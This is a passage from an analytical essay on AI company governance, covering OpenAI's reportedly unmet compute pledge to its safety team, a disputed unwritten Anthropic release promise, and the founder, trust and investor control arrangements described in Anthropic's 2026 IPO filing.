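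That month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20% and had repeatedly turned down requests for computing power. Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough. His statement is consistent with the report but doesn't establish how much the team received, and OpenAI published no figures showing the amount.

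The written promise was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of it. The announcement did not specify how much the team would get each year, so OpenAI could have provided most of the computing power in the fourth year without contradicting the text. According to Fortune's sources, the team was never told the yearly amounts either.

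The announcement was partly a recruiting notice, so OpenAI could begin to benefit from the pledge at once and fulfil it later. That arrangement would appeal to a careless company too. If the reports are right, the episode is evidence against OpenAI's caution at the time, or at least evidence that its priorities changed within a year. It is weaker evidence about the company in 2026, just as a good record from 2023 would be.

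### A promise nobody can find

Some people believed that Anthropic had promised not to release models more capable than anything its competitors offered. The company's March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety was vaguer. In it, Anthropic said that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and that it tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating them, and gave its decision to hold back the first Claude as an example. It did not rule out any future release.

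The stronger version rests on private conversations. After Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 and claimed that it outperformed its rivals, people on LessWrong discussed reports that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had gained the impression of such a commitment from talking to Amodei. A secondhand impression can't show what Amodei said, or whether he was describing a plan or making a promise.

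Other investors had heard something different. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a pitch document in which Anthropic proposed a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic meant to build such models without being the first to release them. But when a company doesn't write its promise down, it's easier for it to leave different audiences with different impressions, and nobody can hold it to the stricter one. Outsiders should give little weight to reports of an unwritten promise, and should be slow to call it broken.

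### Who can change Anthropic's course

If a company's type can change, outsiders may learn more from who controls it than from what it has done. Anthropic's October 26, 2026 filing to sell shares to the public described two arrangements that could protect its mission from its new owners. The first is a share structure with five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The second is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares.

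The other device is a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Seven of Anthropic's co-founders, including Amodei, own it through a company called Founder LLC, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). Ben Mann is not one of them, although Anthropic still considers him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

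Together these arrangements should prevent an investor from forcing faster releases by buying shares. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that they also concentrate authority in a small group whose judgment may shape the company for years. The arrangements keep the same people in charge, but those people's aims could still change. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing their votes. That reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price, but it also means they could keep control with much less of their own money at risk if they chose badly.

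The trust is the main check on the founders. A board with a majority of the trust's appointees could replace the chief executive or refuse to weaken the safety policy. Under Version 3.0, if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report before Anthropic goes ahead. Anthropic used the same argument to justify abandoning its promise to pause.

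The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if they act with employees. Public shareholders can't do this by themselves. The arrangement therefore protects the mission well against outsiders, but less well if the founders change their minds about it and their employees, many of whom own stock, agree. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, so even trustees who used their full powers might not use them to insist on a pause.

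The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. In Mowshowitz's reading, the trust would then run Anthropic. Outsiders would have little evidence for judging the trustees' caution, because other people would have made most of the decisions in the company's record.

Investors can also influence a company without outvoting anyone. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance some of its payments, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. Google bought about $10 billion and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more on certain conditions. Anthropic may need such partners again, and a supplier earns more when its customer expands.

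The voting structure also does not limit how much Anthropic can owe. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing includes $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would come to about $800 million a week, and Anthropic would owe them whether or not it was training anything. A long pause could therefore become harder to afford even if the founders, the trustees and their views on safety stayed the same.
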